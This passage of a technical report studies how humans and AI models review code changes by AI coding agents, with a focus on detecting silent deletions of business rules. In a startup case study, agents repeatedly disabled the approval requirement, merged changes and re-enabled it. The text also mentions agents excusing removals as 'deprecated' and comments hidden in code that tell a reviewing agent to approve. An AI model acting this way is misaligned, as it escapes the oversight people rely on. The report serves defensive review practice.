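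Professional reviewers might do better than 39%. Most participants rated their Python as intermediate, and one said the tasks felt low stakes. But the participants had advantages that a reviewer of the discount edit would lack. They had only one short function to check, and the requirement the function violated was written in a task description they could reopen at any time.

### Why deletions are hard to see

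When an agent deletes a rule, it often deletes the only statement of the requirement that the reviewer would have seen. After the discount edit, the new function looks like correct code for applying a discount. To spot the loss, the reviewer must remember the old condition while reading the added lines and notice that it is missing. *First Come First Served* (2022) cites an experiment in which reviewers with better working memory found more of the defects that involve several places in the code, while memory made little difference for other defects. Finding a line lost in a rewritten file probably depends on memory too.

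The study by Paul and colleagues offers some evidence on missing code. They compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, with 374 that missed one. The overall proportion is not a miss rate, because they collected the two groups separately, the first from review comments and the second from later bug reports. But the kinds of defect differed sharply:

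| Kind of defect | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between parallel processes | 109 | 13 |
| Missing or inadequate check of input | 9 | 72 |
| Missing or inadequate access control | 8 | 58 |

Reviewers mostly caught defects that they could recognise from a few lines, and missed those that required running the code or understanding more of the program. Some missing code is easy to spot. A programmer who sees code open a file knows to look for the line that closes it, so they are likely to notice when a resource isn't released. But in the new discount function, only the unused date might prompt a reviewer to look for an expiry rule. The difference between the defects reviewers caught and those they missed may partly reflect how Paul and colleagues found them, since a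 dangerous function that reviewers miss enters the bug reports only if somebody notices it later.

They also found that the number of directories in a change was the strongest predictor of whether reviewers caught a defect. Reviewers were more likely to miss one when the change spanned more directories. The odds of catching a defect were about 4.5 times as high if the change was labelled a bug fix, perhaps because reviewers are more cautious with those. Reviewers who had often reviewed the same file before were also more likely to catch a defect. But those who had done more reviews overall were less likely to, possibly because they were tired or had less time for each one. The number of reviewers made no significant difference.

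The size of a change and the order of its files affect what reviewers catch. According to *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), a large change across many files often involves more than a reviewer can hold in memory. *Does Order Matter?* reports that reviewers tend to be less attentive to the later parts of a change. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so a removal in `utils.py` may get less attention than one in `api.py`.

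### How people review agents' pull requests

Many pull requests from AI coding agents get no human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 such pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61% had no review and 23% had reviews only from AI tools, so people reviewed about 16%.

The contrast with people's own pull requests is smaller than this suggests. In the repositories where the researchers had samples of both, the figures were:

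| Who reviewed the request | Requests by agents | Requests by people |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI tools only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and AI tools | 24.4% | 14.3% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' requests and about 30% of people's requests. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix something or rerun the tests, compared with under 2% on people's requests. The remaining comments include brief approvals and thanks, so they don't measure careful reading either. But someone may have read a change without commenting.

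*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers only merged pull requests, over a longer period. The share of agents' pull requests merged without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to nearly the level for people's pull requests, about 14%, by early 2026. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' pull requests get more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. The developer knows what they asked for, so they may notice a silent destructive edit that has nothing to do with the task, but they may also be looking only for the feature they wanted.

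Even if more changes get a review, each review may become less thorough. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents, covering 11,429 reviews in the first seven months of 2025. The table compares the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth:

| Measure | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
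| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the same repositories, approval of people's pull requests fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people inspect less after many good experiences. They point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most.

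Reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the agents' code had improved. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be reasonable if quality had improved. They found that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which counts against a general improvement in agents. But each reviewer's experience grows over time, so the data can hardly separate the effect of experience from that of better agents.

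*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviewers, slightly weakens the case for habituation. The comments that people did write stayed as specific and as varied in vocabulary as before, and were just as likely to ask for something concrete. The rise in approval was gradual. A team that waits for reviewers' comments to become vague before it worries about habituation may therefore miss it.

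### How reviewers come to rely on the agent

Overreliance means accepting a system's output more readily than its reliability justifies. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described several habits that lead to it. One said that test results were easier to review than code. Another argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people made sure the tests captured every requirement. That is reasonable, but few projects have tests that thorough, and the shop doesn't.

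Some developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of its work. A plan for the discount task would include adding a currency field, but it would not show that the agent later lost a line while copying. Developers also trusted the agent more in areas they knew less about, although reading code helps only if the reader knows what it should do. One developer read every line of a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, decided that the code "looked legit", and released it.

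Reviewers may give agents' plans little scrutiny. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports interviews with ten practitioners, six of whom described skimming or rushing their reviews of agents' plans. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the result or expected to inspect it later. Neither the plan nor the code gets a close review if the person approving the plan relies on the code review and the code reviewer relies on the plan.

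### What a recorded approval proves

GitHub can require an approval from someone other than the author before a merge. The record shows which account approved the change, but not whether a person read it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines this problem at a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. Excluding automatic library updates, all 263 merges into the main branch between 3 and 16 October 2026 had an approval from a second account and a passing check. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was submitted by an agent using Manji's account.

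As the team intended, an agent reviewed colleagues' changes, confirmed that the tests had passed and approved the changes under Manji's name. Manji made some of these decisions personally and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which, so nobody can tell how many of the 71 approved changes went unread.

Approvals by the other engineers are also hard to interpret. One of them used agents to read the diff and draft the review, then checked the agents' findings before posting it. Someone who works this way can dismiss false alarms but may miss whatever the agents missed. On 14 October, an engineer approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review. The pull requests changed 1,325 lines in total, which would take more than six and a half hours to review at 200 lines an hour, the speed above which Krutauz and colleagues counted a review as rushed. The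 engineer may have read the code beforehand, but we can't tell from the record.

Conditions attached to an approval can also get lost. An engineer approved two pull requests provided that someone first fixed a wrong figure. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and they were merged without the fix.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and accepting approvals only from a list of people. The agents also must not be able to change that rule. In late September and early October, agents at the startup repeatedly switched off the approval requirement, merged a change and switched the requirement back on. These measures would at least show that a person made the decision, but not how carefully that person read the change.

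### A review procedure for removals

Manji's two engineers both said their reviews were useful when they tested the change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. This fits the finding in *Looks Fine to Me* that targeted tests exposed most defects and generic checks did not. The procedure below applies this idea to removals. Each step has some support in the evidence, but none of these studies tested them together.

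1. **Keep the change small.** Ask the agent to work in as few directories as possible, and to put code that it only moves in a separate commit.
2. **Show the removals first.** Put the list from the inventory comparison ahead of the agent's description and the added code, so that neither the order of the files nor a convincing summary draws attention away from it.
3. **Require a reason for each removal.** The agent should point to the part of the request that calls for the removal, the new code that replaces the old, or evidence that nobody uses it. Words like "redundant" or "deprecated" are not enough.
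4. **Test the case that the removed code handled.** Write down the expected result, then run the baseline and the new version. Writing it down first makes it harder to overlook a wrong answer, as participants did in five of the tasks above.
5. **After a correction, list the removals again.** Compare the corrected version with the original baseline, and repeat the test, since a correction may not work or may remove something else. The reviewer can skip any entry they have already checked, as long as the related code is the same, which makes repeated reviews less tiring.
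6. **Approve one exact version.** A person should do this from an account that no agent can use. If anything still needs fixing, the reviewer should request changes instead of approving with a condition.

The full diff for the discount edit might have 300 lines, which would take an hour and a half to review at 200 lines an hour. The list of removals has one entry, the expiry check. The reviewer can see from its condition that they should test a date after the code has expired. They write down 100 as the price they expect on 1 July for an item costing 100. The baseline returns 100 and the new version returns 80, so they reject the change. They didn't need to know the shop's rule in advance because they could read it in the removed line.

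This procedure works less well when the removed code has no visible result, such as a line that writes to a log. The reviewer then has to ask whoever uses the log. It also works only if the list of removals is complete.

A team can measure its own reviewers the way researchers do. It could take 40 past changes, delete one needed statement from 20 of them, and ask reviewers who haven't seen the changes to judge all 40. The false alarm rate is the share of the 20 intact changes that reviewers flag. If they miss 8 of the 20 deletions, their miss rate is 40%, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. Reviewers should know that the team runs these tests, and the altered copies need to stay in a separate repository so that nobody can merge them by accident.

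## Using AI models to review an agent's changes

A model can review a change in under a minute for about ten cents, so a team can afford to have every change reviewed, including the many that no person reads. But in a November 2026 experiment, model reviewers accepted at least 45% of the faulty patches at every setting. They do much better when the rule a change breaks is written down or easy to infer from the code.

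### Setting up a reviewer

A model reviewer is usually a coding agent with different instructions. It works in a fresh session, without the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code. The team decides what else to give it:

| Input | What it adds | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | Shows what the user asked for | Leaves out what the user took for granted |
| Diff against the baseline | Shows the removed lines | One removal is easy to miss in a long diff |
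| Whole repository | Shows code that depends on the change | Takes more time and money to search |
| Author's explanation | Gives reasons for removals | May persuade the reviewer to accept a bad reason |
| Ability to run code | Lets the reviewer test a suspicion | Needs an isolated copy of the project |

The reviewer needs the repository because a fault can depend on code outside the diff. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) describes a change to Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code. The change made one function expect a different kind of table number, but unchanged code elsewhere still supplied the old kind. A reviewer with only the diff could not have seen the mismatch.

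Showing the reviewer the agent's explanation of a change requires more caution. Yang and colleagues cite research in which the framing of a change biased models' security reviews. In the Makefile case, a reviewer might have accepted the agent's claim that the lost commands were "deprecated". One precaution is to ask the reviewer for a verdict before showing it the explanation.

Most AI reviewers return a pass or fail, a list of findings, or both. Some return a corrected program, which can cause new damage. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review each other's solutions to 116 programming problems without running any code. Claude's reviews raised the share of GPT-5.5's solutions that passed the tests from 71.6% to 89.7%. But GPT-5.5's reviews lowered the share for Claude's solutions from 91.4% to 82.8%, repairing three programs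 and breaking 13 that had worked. The reviewer should therefore have no permission to edit the code, and any fix it suggests should go through the same checks as other changes.

### An experiment with 810 reviews

Shen and colleagues tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 Django patches. The models were Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, in order from most to least expensive. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers.

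Coding agents had written all the patches, and all had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The researchers classified 35 as correct and 55 as wrong, nearly all of the latter because they failed the stronger SWE-ABS tests by Yu and colleagues. The reviewer saw the problem description and the repository with the patch applied. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but had no internet access and did not see the official fix, the scoring tests or the messages of the agent that wrote the patch. The researchers instructed it to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

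| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Low | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 4.4 cents |
| Opus | Medium | 26 of 55 (47%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 9.5 cents |
| Opus | High | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet | Low | 36 of 55 (65%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet | Medium | 33 of 55 (60%) | 3 of 35 (9%) | 2.7 cents |
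| Sonnet | High | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 (9%) | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku | Low | 43 of 55 (78%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku | Medium | 35 of 55 (64%) | 7 of 35 (20%) | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku | High | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 (11%) | 0.8 cents |

Every model missed fewer wrong patches at higher effort. For Opus, nearly all the improvement came between low and medium effort, and its verdicts at medium and high effort differed on only three wrong patches. Sonnet and Haiku improved a lot at high effort, though Sonnet's overall improvement narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance. Haiku at high effort caught almost as many wrong patches as Opus at medium effort, for about a twelfth of the cost.

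The low false alarm rates overstate the models' skill as reviewers, because a reviewer that accepts patches by default will seldom reject a correct one. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 of the 90 patches without using any of the reasoning steps that normally come before an answer, and no model rejected a patch when it skipped these steps. The sample is also small. For Opus at medium effort, the 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 60% for the miss rate and 2% to 19% for the false alarm rate.

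Django is a public project, and Opus seems to remember many of its fixes. Opus was asked to write each official fix from the problem description alone. For 38 of 67 problems, it reproduced every line of the fix that it could not have copied from the description. Remembering the fix did not help it review. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for problems whose fix it fully remembered, and 27% of those for the other problems. Perhaps it accepted patches that resembled the fix it remembered, but the problems it remembered may also be harder. The rates could therefore be quite different on a company's private code.

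### The dispute over which patches were wrong

Opus later classified 32 of the 55 wrong patches as lacking behaviour that the problem description did not require, so many of the acceptances may have been reasonable. Opus at medium effort accepted 9 of the other 23 wrong patches (39%). It accepted only one of the six patches that clearly broke a stated requirement, but with six cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

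Reclassifying the 32 patches as correct would also raise the reviewer's false alarm rate. Opus at medium effort rejected 15 of them, so its rate in this sample would rise from 6% to 25% (17 of 67). The dispute therefore leaves both error rates uncertain.

Two of the three researchers have a stake in the subject. Zax Shen develops Trust My Bot, a system that has a model review each change before it goes further, and Hanling Zhang belongs to the same organisation. Their main conclusion, that no setting makes a strong gate, does little to promote such a system. But they corrected 11 of the 90 labels after seeing the reviews, and Shen made the final decision on each. The corrections lowered Opus's miss rate at medium effort from 55% to 47% and its false alarm rate from 13% to 6%. The researchers checked every label against written rules, changed labels in both directions and published the original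 results, which reduces the concern about bias but does not remove it.

### How many wrong patches remain

The share of accepted patches that are wrong also depends on how many wrong patches arrive. SWE-ABS rejects 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the original tests. For 1,000 such patches and Opus at medium effort, the calculation is:

```text
Wrong patches:                 167
Correct patches:               833
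Wrong patches accepted:        167 × 26/55 = 79
Correct patches accepted:      833 × 33/35 = 785
Wrong share of those accepted: 79 / (79 + 785) = 9.1%
```

At medium effort, the reviewer lowers the share of wrong patches from 16.7% to 9.1%. It rejects 88 wrong patches and 48 correct ones, so about a third of its rejections are false alarms. The 1,000 reviews cost about $95, or just over a dollar for each wrong patch caught, which is cheap if the alternative is finding the fault after release. At low effort, 12.5% of the accepted patches would be wrong. If half the incoming patches were wrong, a third of those accepted at medium effort would also be wrong.

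### Reviews that describe the fault and pass the patch

Across all nine settings, the reviewers accepted a wrong patch 290 times. In 111 of these reviews, the feedback described the defect that made the patch wrong, but the reviewer decided that it did not justify a rejection, perhaps because the problem description didn't mention the affected behaviour.

Of the 290 reviews that accepted an incorrect patch, 163 named a specific functional concern, which a team would lose by recording only the verdict. If each of those concerns had held up the patch, the combined miss rate across the settings would have fallen from 59% to 26%. The false alarm rate would also have risen, but the size of the increase is unknown because Shen and colleagues did not count such concerns in reviews that accepted correct patches.

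For silent destructive edits, the rule for rejecting a change needs to be stricter than in this experiment. The discount task did not mention expired codes, so a reviewer that compares the code only with the task could notice the missing check and pass it. As with regression tests, behaviour that exists in the baseline should count as required unless the task says otherwise. The instructions could say:

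```text
For each removed statement, find an input for which it changed the result.
Run that input on the baseline and on the new version.
If the results differ and the task does not ask for this, fail the change.
If you cannot tell, list the removal for a person to decide.
```

Nobody has measured the error rates of these instructions, but they give the report's reader something to check. In the Django experiment, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch included either an input and its result or a command the reviewer had run and its output, so a developer could often confirm or dismiss the claim by trying the same input or command.

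### Why other experiments found very different miss rates

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) found that six models accepted only about 1% of faulty programs. These were short Python and Java programs, each with a written requirement. The Django reviewers had to judge a change to a large project from a sometimes incomplete description, and the original tests had already filtered out the easier faults. A reviewer that sees only changes that pass the tests will miss a larger share of faults than an equally good reviewer that sees every change.

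When Farrag asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict, the false alarm rate rose from 3.7% to 5.9%. The extra output was usually useful, since 93.1% of the fixes for correctly rejected programs passed the tests. An earlier study of the same programs found far more false alarms, partly because some programs labelled correct were faulty. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had already passed one check of their labels. A team should therefore confirm that a rejected change is sound before counting the rejection as a false alarm.

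Yang and colleagues used larger and more realistic changes. They traced 265 known security flaws in nine projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL, to the changes that introduced them, and asked eight models to review those changes. The miss rate ranged from 22% for Grok 4.6 to 68% for MiniMax M3. On average, the models found 73% of the flaws in memory handling but only 52% of the logic errors, which would include a missing business rule such as the expiry check.

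In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file involved in the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. Blocking a merge on any finding would still stop these changes, though the developer might then repair the wrong thing. It would also stop many repaired changes, because after the researchers fixed the flaw, the models still reported something in one of those files in about three-quarters of their reviews. Some of these findings may have been other real bugs.

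### When the code does not reveal the rule

Zietsman (2026) tested how much a reviewer depends on clues in the code. In the first experiment, Claude reviewed five functions, each with one planted bug of a familiar kind, such as a wrong leap-year rule. It caught all five bugs in all five attempts.

The next five functions broke industry-specific rules, such as how to calculate an insurance premium for part of a year. At first, the comments in the code stated the rules, so Claude could compare the code with them. Zietsman then replaced the comments with neutral ones. Claude still caught three bugs every time, partly because the code contained hints, and a fourth bug in four of five attempts. It never caught the fifth, which used an ordinary method of estimating interest rates instead of the market's conventional one. In all five attempts, Claude objected to something else and declared the calculation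 correct.

A third experiment used four reviewers and five more functions. The table shows how many of its five attempts each reviewer got right:

| Rule that the code broke | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserve for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
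| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the aircraft function, the fuel reserves for jets and propeller planes were swapped. Claude missed this and stated in every attempt that the swapped values were the official ones. Amazon Q caught the gas bug in all five attempts until Zietsman removed an unused import that hinted at the answer.

Zietsman chose these 15 bugs to test an argument for written specifications, so the percentages can't be generalized to ordinary code. Tests written for each bug caught all 15, but whoever wrote the tests knew where the bugs were. The experiments do show that the same reviewer's detection rate can fall from 100% to 0% when neither the code nor the reviewer's training reveals the rule.

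The discount function falls at the easy end of this range. After the edit, a version with a written rule might look like this:

```python
def apply_discount(price, code, today):
    """Return the price to charge. An expired code gives no discount."""
    return price * (1 - code.rate)
```

The comment contradicts the code, so most current models would probably detect the error. If the comment's second sentence were removed, the unused date would still be a clue, as would the fact that shops don't normally accept expired codes.

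Suppose instead that the shop lets members use a code for a week after it expires, and the agent deletes that exception along with everything that refers to it. The remaining function treats members like everyone else, as most shops would, so a reviewer that sees only the new version has no reason to object. The diff would show the old behaviour, but only a written rule would show that the shop still wants it. The rule should be kept with the protected tests rather than in a code comment, which an agent could delete when it rewrites the file.

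### Evidence on missing code

The closest measurement of how well models notice missing code comes from *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). Song planted one error of each of five kinds, including missing functionality, in 30 pieces of work. Ten were Python code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. In the four set-ups for which Song reports results by kind of error, reviewers found 14% to 21% of the cases of missing functionality, compared with 35% to 58% of the factual errors.

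These reviewers saw only the finished work, not an earlier version. The result suggests that a model asked to read a rewritten file will often fail to notice what is missing, much like a person. It doesn't show how a model would do with a diff or a list of removals, and there seem to be no direct tests of that. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because Song counted successes with an automatic text match that nobody checked by hand, and all the material was in Korean.

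A team can fill this gap for its own code by giving models the same planted-deletion test as its human reviewers. The test should use many different changes instead of repeating a few. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) ran several versions of a review system three times each on the same eight cases. One version found the planted defect in 22 of 24 attempts and another in 14. The difference looked statistically significant until Kwon accounted for the 24 attempts covering only eight defects. Two sets of reviews with identical instructions also differed, finding 15 and 20.

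### Whether a second model helps

Different models miss different faults, as Gemini's success with the aircraft function shows, but they also miss many of the same ones. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the three leading models together found 90% of the flaws, compared with 78% for the best one alone. Adding the other five models raised this only to 91%. All eight missed the same 23 flaws, though we would expect fewer than one such flaw if their misses were independent. Another model did the scoring, which may have made it unfairly hard to get credit for some of the 23.

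In the Django experiment, Opus at medium effort missed 47% of the wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort missed 51%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 24%. Both missed 21 of 55, or 38%, so using the two together still catches more wrong patches than using either one alone.

Choosing a reviewer from another company may matter less than it seems. Song found that one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, while two by Claude caught 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the mixed pair's advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer. Studies of models that judge text had similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that models' errors had a correlation of about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 across families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026)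 found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company, and that mixing stronger and weaker models reduced the overlap more than mixing companies did.

Extra reviewers also add false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly reject 6% of sound changes, and all three must approve, together they will wrongly reject up to about 17%. If only a majority must approve, there are fewer false alarms, but a fault that only one reviewer notices gets through.

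### The case for replacing human reviewers

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents should replace people as the routine reviewers of code. The paper contains no new experiment. Review is meant to find defects, enforce standards, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of changes, and Monperrus argues that agents can do all of this more cheaply. Monperrus also argues that having people review agents' code will not work, because subtle faults are hard to see in plausible code, so approval becomes a formality, and because the review queue grows as agents write faster. Developers at large companies already spend 10% to 15% of their time on review.

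Monperrus proposes having several independent agents review each change and requiring them to agree. People would handle high-risk changes, new designs, regulated code and anything that depends on requirements no agent has seen.

The criticism of human review is largely justified. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people failed to fix 61% of the silent defects, and many approvals in real projects involve little or no reading. The cost argument is also strong, since 1,000 model reviews cost about $95.

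The claim that agents find defects at least as well as people has much weaker support. Monperrus relies partly on agents' success on SWE-bench, but that benchmark measures how well they write code that passes tests. Every wrong patch in the Django experiment had passed those tests. The miss rates of 45% to 78% for models and 61% for people also don't show which is better at finding defects, because the tasks differed. The people had to repair the fault as well as notice it, but they had only a short function to check and a full list of requirements.

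Monperrus's safeguards would help less than the paper suggests. Agreement between agents offers little protection against faults they all miss. Monperrus also wants reviewers to admit when they are unsure, but Claude was confidently wrong about the fuel reserves. Monperrus concedes that nobody has a complete defence against instructions hidden in code, such as a comment telling the reviewing agent to approve the change.

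The exception for requirements no agent has seen may cover a great many cases. The shop's extra week for members is such a requirement if nobody has written it down, and many programs are full of similar rules. The agents could not tell from the task or the new code that they should pass this change to a person. They could tell from a list of removals, if the team requires a person to decide on every removal that was not part of the task.

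That person must also know the rule or be able to find someone who does. Monperrus accepts that ending routine human review would reduce the informal conversations through which teams share such knowledge, and suggests working in pairs and mentoring as replacements. Until a team writes down its rules, it has a practical reason to keep people familiar with the code, even if a model finds more of the ordinary bugs.

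## Combining the checks over a long run

No check catches every silent destructive edit, and a run of several hundred changes gives each check several hundred chances to miss one. Before relying on a set of checks, a team needs to estimate how much damage will get past all of them. It also needs a way to find that damage later and undo it.

### The chance that damage escapes

Suppose a share p of an agent's changes is destructive, and the combined checks miss a share m of those. Each change then has a chance of pm of being destructive and getting through. For n changes:

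```text
chance of at least one escape = 1 - (1 - pm)^n
expected number of escapes    = npm
```

As an illustration, suppose a run has 200 changes, 2% of them destructive, and three checks that miss 40%, 50% and 60% of destructive changes. If the checks' misses are independent, together they miss 40% × 50% × 60%, or 12%. But if the other two checks also miss everything that the best one misses, the combined miss rate is still 40%.

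| Overlap between the checks' misses | Combined miss rate | Expected escapes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than chance | 12% | 0.5 | 38% |
| Partial | 24% | 1.0 | 62% |
| Complete | 40% | 1.6 | 80% |

In the middle row, the second check misses 75% of what the first missed, and the third misses 80% of what the first two missed. The combined miss rate can also fall below 12% if each check is good at catching the changes the others tend to miss. To keep the chance of an escape under 5% in this run, the checks together could miss only about 1.3% of destructive changes.

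The formula assumes that every change carries the same risk, but agents' failures tend to cluster in difficult stretches of work. This clustering makes it somewhat less likely that at least one destructive edit escapes the checks, without changing the expected number of escapes.

### Why shared blind spots matter

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) measures a second reviewer's value by its chance of catching a fault that the first one missed, which a reviewer's overall miss rate doesn't show. In the discount example, the existing tests and a reviewer who reads only the new code can both miss the loss of the rule for expired discount codes, because neither the tests nor the new code mentions it. The list of removals comes from the old code, so it can reveal the loss even if no one documented the rule.

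Misses also coincide because some faults are hard for any check to find. For each model, Yang and colleagues sorted the security flaws by how many of the other models found them. Seven of the eight models found at least 90% of the easy flaws. The best four models found about half of the flaws that few others found, and the rest found at most a fifth. A team that measures its checks mostly on easy faults will therefore overestimate its protection against hard ones.

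Reviewing code in a fresh session seems to help more than changing the model. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) planted 46 faults in three small services. Tests written by a model in a fresh session caught more faults than those written by the agent that built the software, though a few of the new tests treated incorrect behaviour as correct. Tests written by another company's model did not catch more.

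Checks need to be accurate as well as independent of each other. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) found almost no correlation between the errors of two models that judged code repairs, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate correlation. When each model judged 70% of the repairs, one had an error rate of 4% and the other 24%.

Combining different kinds of check is a more promising approach. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that had to pass machine-checked proofs, tests with known answers, tests against other programs and timing checks. A proof covers every input, but only for the properties somebody has specified, so the other checks are there to catch faults that those properties don't cover. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) treats whether the layers protecting an agent fail independently enough as an open question. A team should therefore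 measure how often its own checks miss the same faults instead of multiplying published miss rates.

### When to run each check

Running every check after every commit would take too long, so the cheap ones run often and the expensive ones less often:

| When | What to run | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Every commit | Build, tests selected for the change, list of removals | Catch obvious damage within minutes |
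| Every checkpoint | All protected tests, model review of the combined diff, new snapshot | Record a version worth returning to |
| Every night | Repeated runs of the tests, mutation testing of changed code, a trial restore | Find gaps in the checks themselves |

At a checkpoint, the agent pauses for a full set of checks. The review covers all changes since the last checkpoint, because two deletions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Each commit should do one thing, such as adding the currency field, so that its list of removals is short and the team can undo it without losing other work.

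Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a two-week run in which 16 agents wrote 100,000 lines of code. For quick feedback, the agents could run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent kept the same sample throughout, so it could recognise a new failure, and samples differed between agents. If a change breaks one test, an agent with a 10% sample has a 10% chance of seeing the failure. With 16 independent samples, there is an 81% chance that at least one includes that test, but the 15 agents that didn't make the change can see the failure only after they receive the change.

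Near the end of the project, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini responded with a stricter CI gate to block commits that broke working code, but gives no figures for how much it helped.

### Rules that stop the run

The most important rule is that no new task starts while a test that passed on the baseline is failing, unless a person has retired that test. Agents do worse when they inherit failures, and they seldom repair them later. A repair can cause more damage, so the agent should be limited to perhaps two attempts before the team reverts the change. When several agents work in parallel, a failure should stop merges into the shared version, but the agents can finish their current work on their own branches.

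The run should also pause for a person in these cases:

- A change removes a test, a public command, a setting or a database table that the task did not name.
- A single change removes far more statements than usual.
- The removals since a person last looked add up to more than a set limit.

The last rule catches an agent that deletes a little in each of many commits. A team can set both numerical limits from its own history, for example at a level that 95% of past accepted work stayed under. No such limit would catch the discount edit, which removed one statement, so any removal without an accepted explanation should block the next checkpoint, however small.

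### Finding the change at fault

Suppose that, 200 commits after the baseline, somebody notices that the shop accepts expired codes. They write a test for 1 July and confirm that it passes on the baseline and fails on the current version. Git can then find the commit responsible by halving the history:

```bash
git bisect start HEAD baseline
git bisect run python /protected/check_expiry.py
```

The label `baseline` marks the known good version. Git tests the version in the middle, discards the half of the history that cannot contain the change, and repeats. Searching 200 commits takes at most eight tests. The script returns 0 for a pass, 1 for a failure and 125 for a version it cannot test. It needs to be outside the repository, or Git may replace it with an older copy during the search.

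An unstable test can send the search into the wrong half, so the script should run such a test several times on each version. If a fault needs two changes, the search finds only the later one. Carlini's agents had a similar problem when they searched by file. The testing program compiled most of the Linux kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and the remaining files with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the program narrowed down which files were at fault, but some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together.

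### Rolling back when later work depends on the damage

If the faulty change is the latest one, the team can return to the version before it. This becomes harder once later code depends on the faulty change. Suppose an agent added refunds after the expiry check disappeared, and used `apply_discount` with the current date to work out what a customer had paid. A customer who paid 80 on 1 June returns the item on 1 July and correctly gets 80 back. If the team now restores the expiry check, `apply_discount` returns 100 for 1 July, and the shop refunds 20 too much.

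The team has three options:

- Return to the last good version. This is the safest for the code, but the agent has to redo everything since then.
- Undo only the faulty commit with `git revert`. This keeps the later work, but also removes the currency field, which other code may now use.
- Restore only the missing line. This keeps the most work, but the team must also change the refund code to use the date of purchase.

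For the second and third options, someone should look for code that was written after the damage and uses the damaged part. The existing refund tests may not help, since their expected results may have come from the faulty version. Rolling back the code also leaves wrong prices in past orders. The team has to correct these separately, because restoring an old database snapshot would erase newer orders.

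### How far apart to put checkpoints

Frequent checkpoints take time, but infrequent ones mean more work to redo after a failure. A simple model helps to find a balance. Let C be the time a full check takes, R the time to redo one change, and q the share of changes with damage that the checkpoint would catch. If there are k changes between checkpoints and the team goes back to just before the faulty one, the agent has to redo an average of (k + 1)/2 changes:

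```text
time per change = C/k + qR(k + 1)/2
best spacing    = square root of (2C / qR)
```

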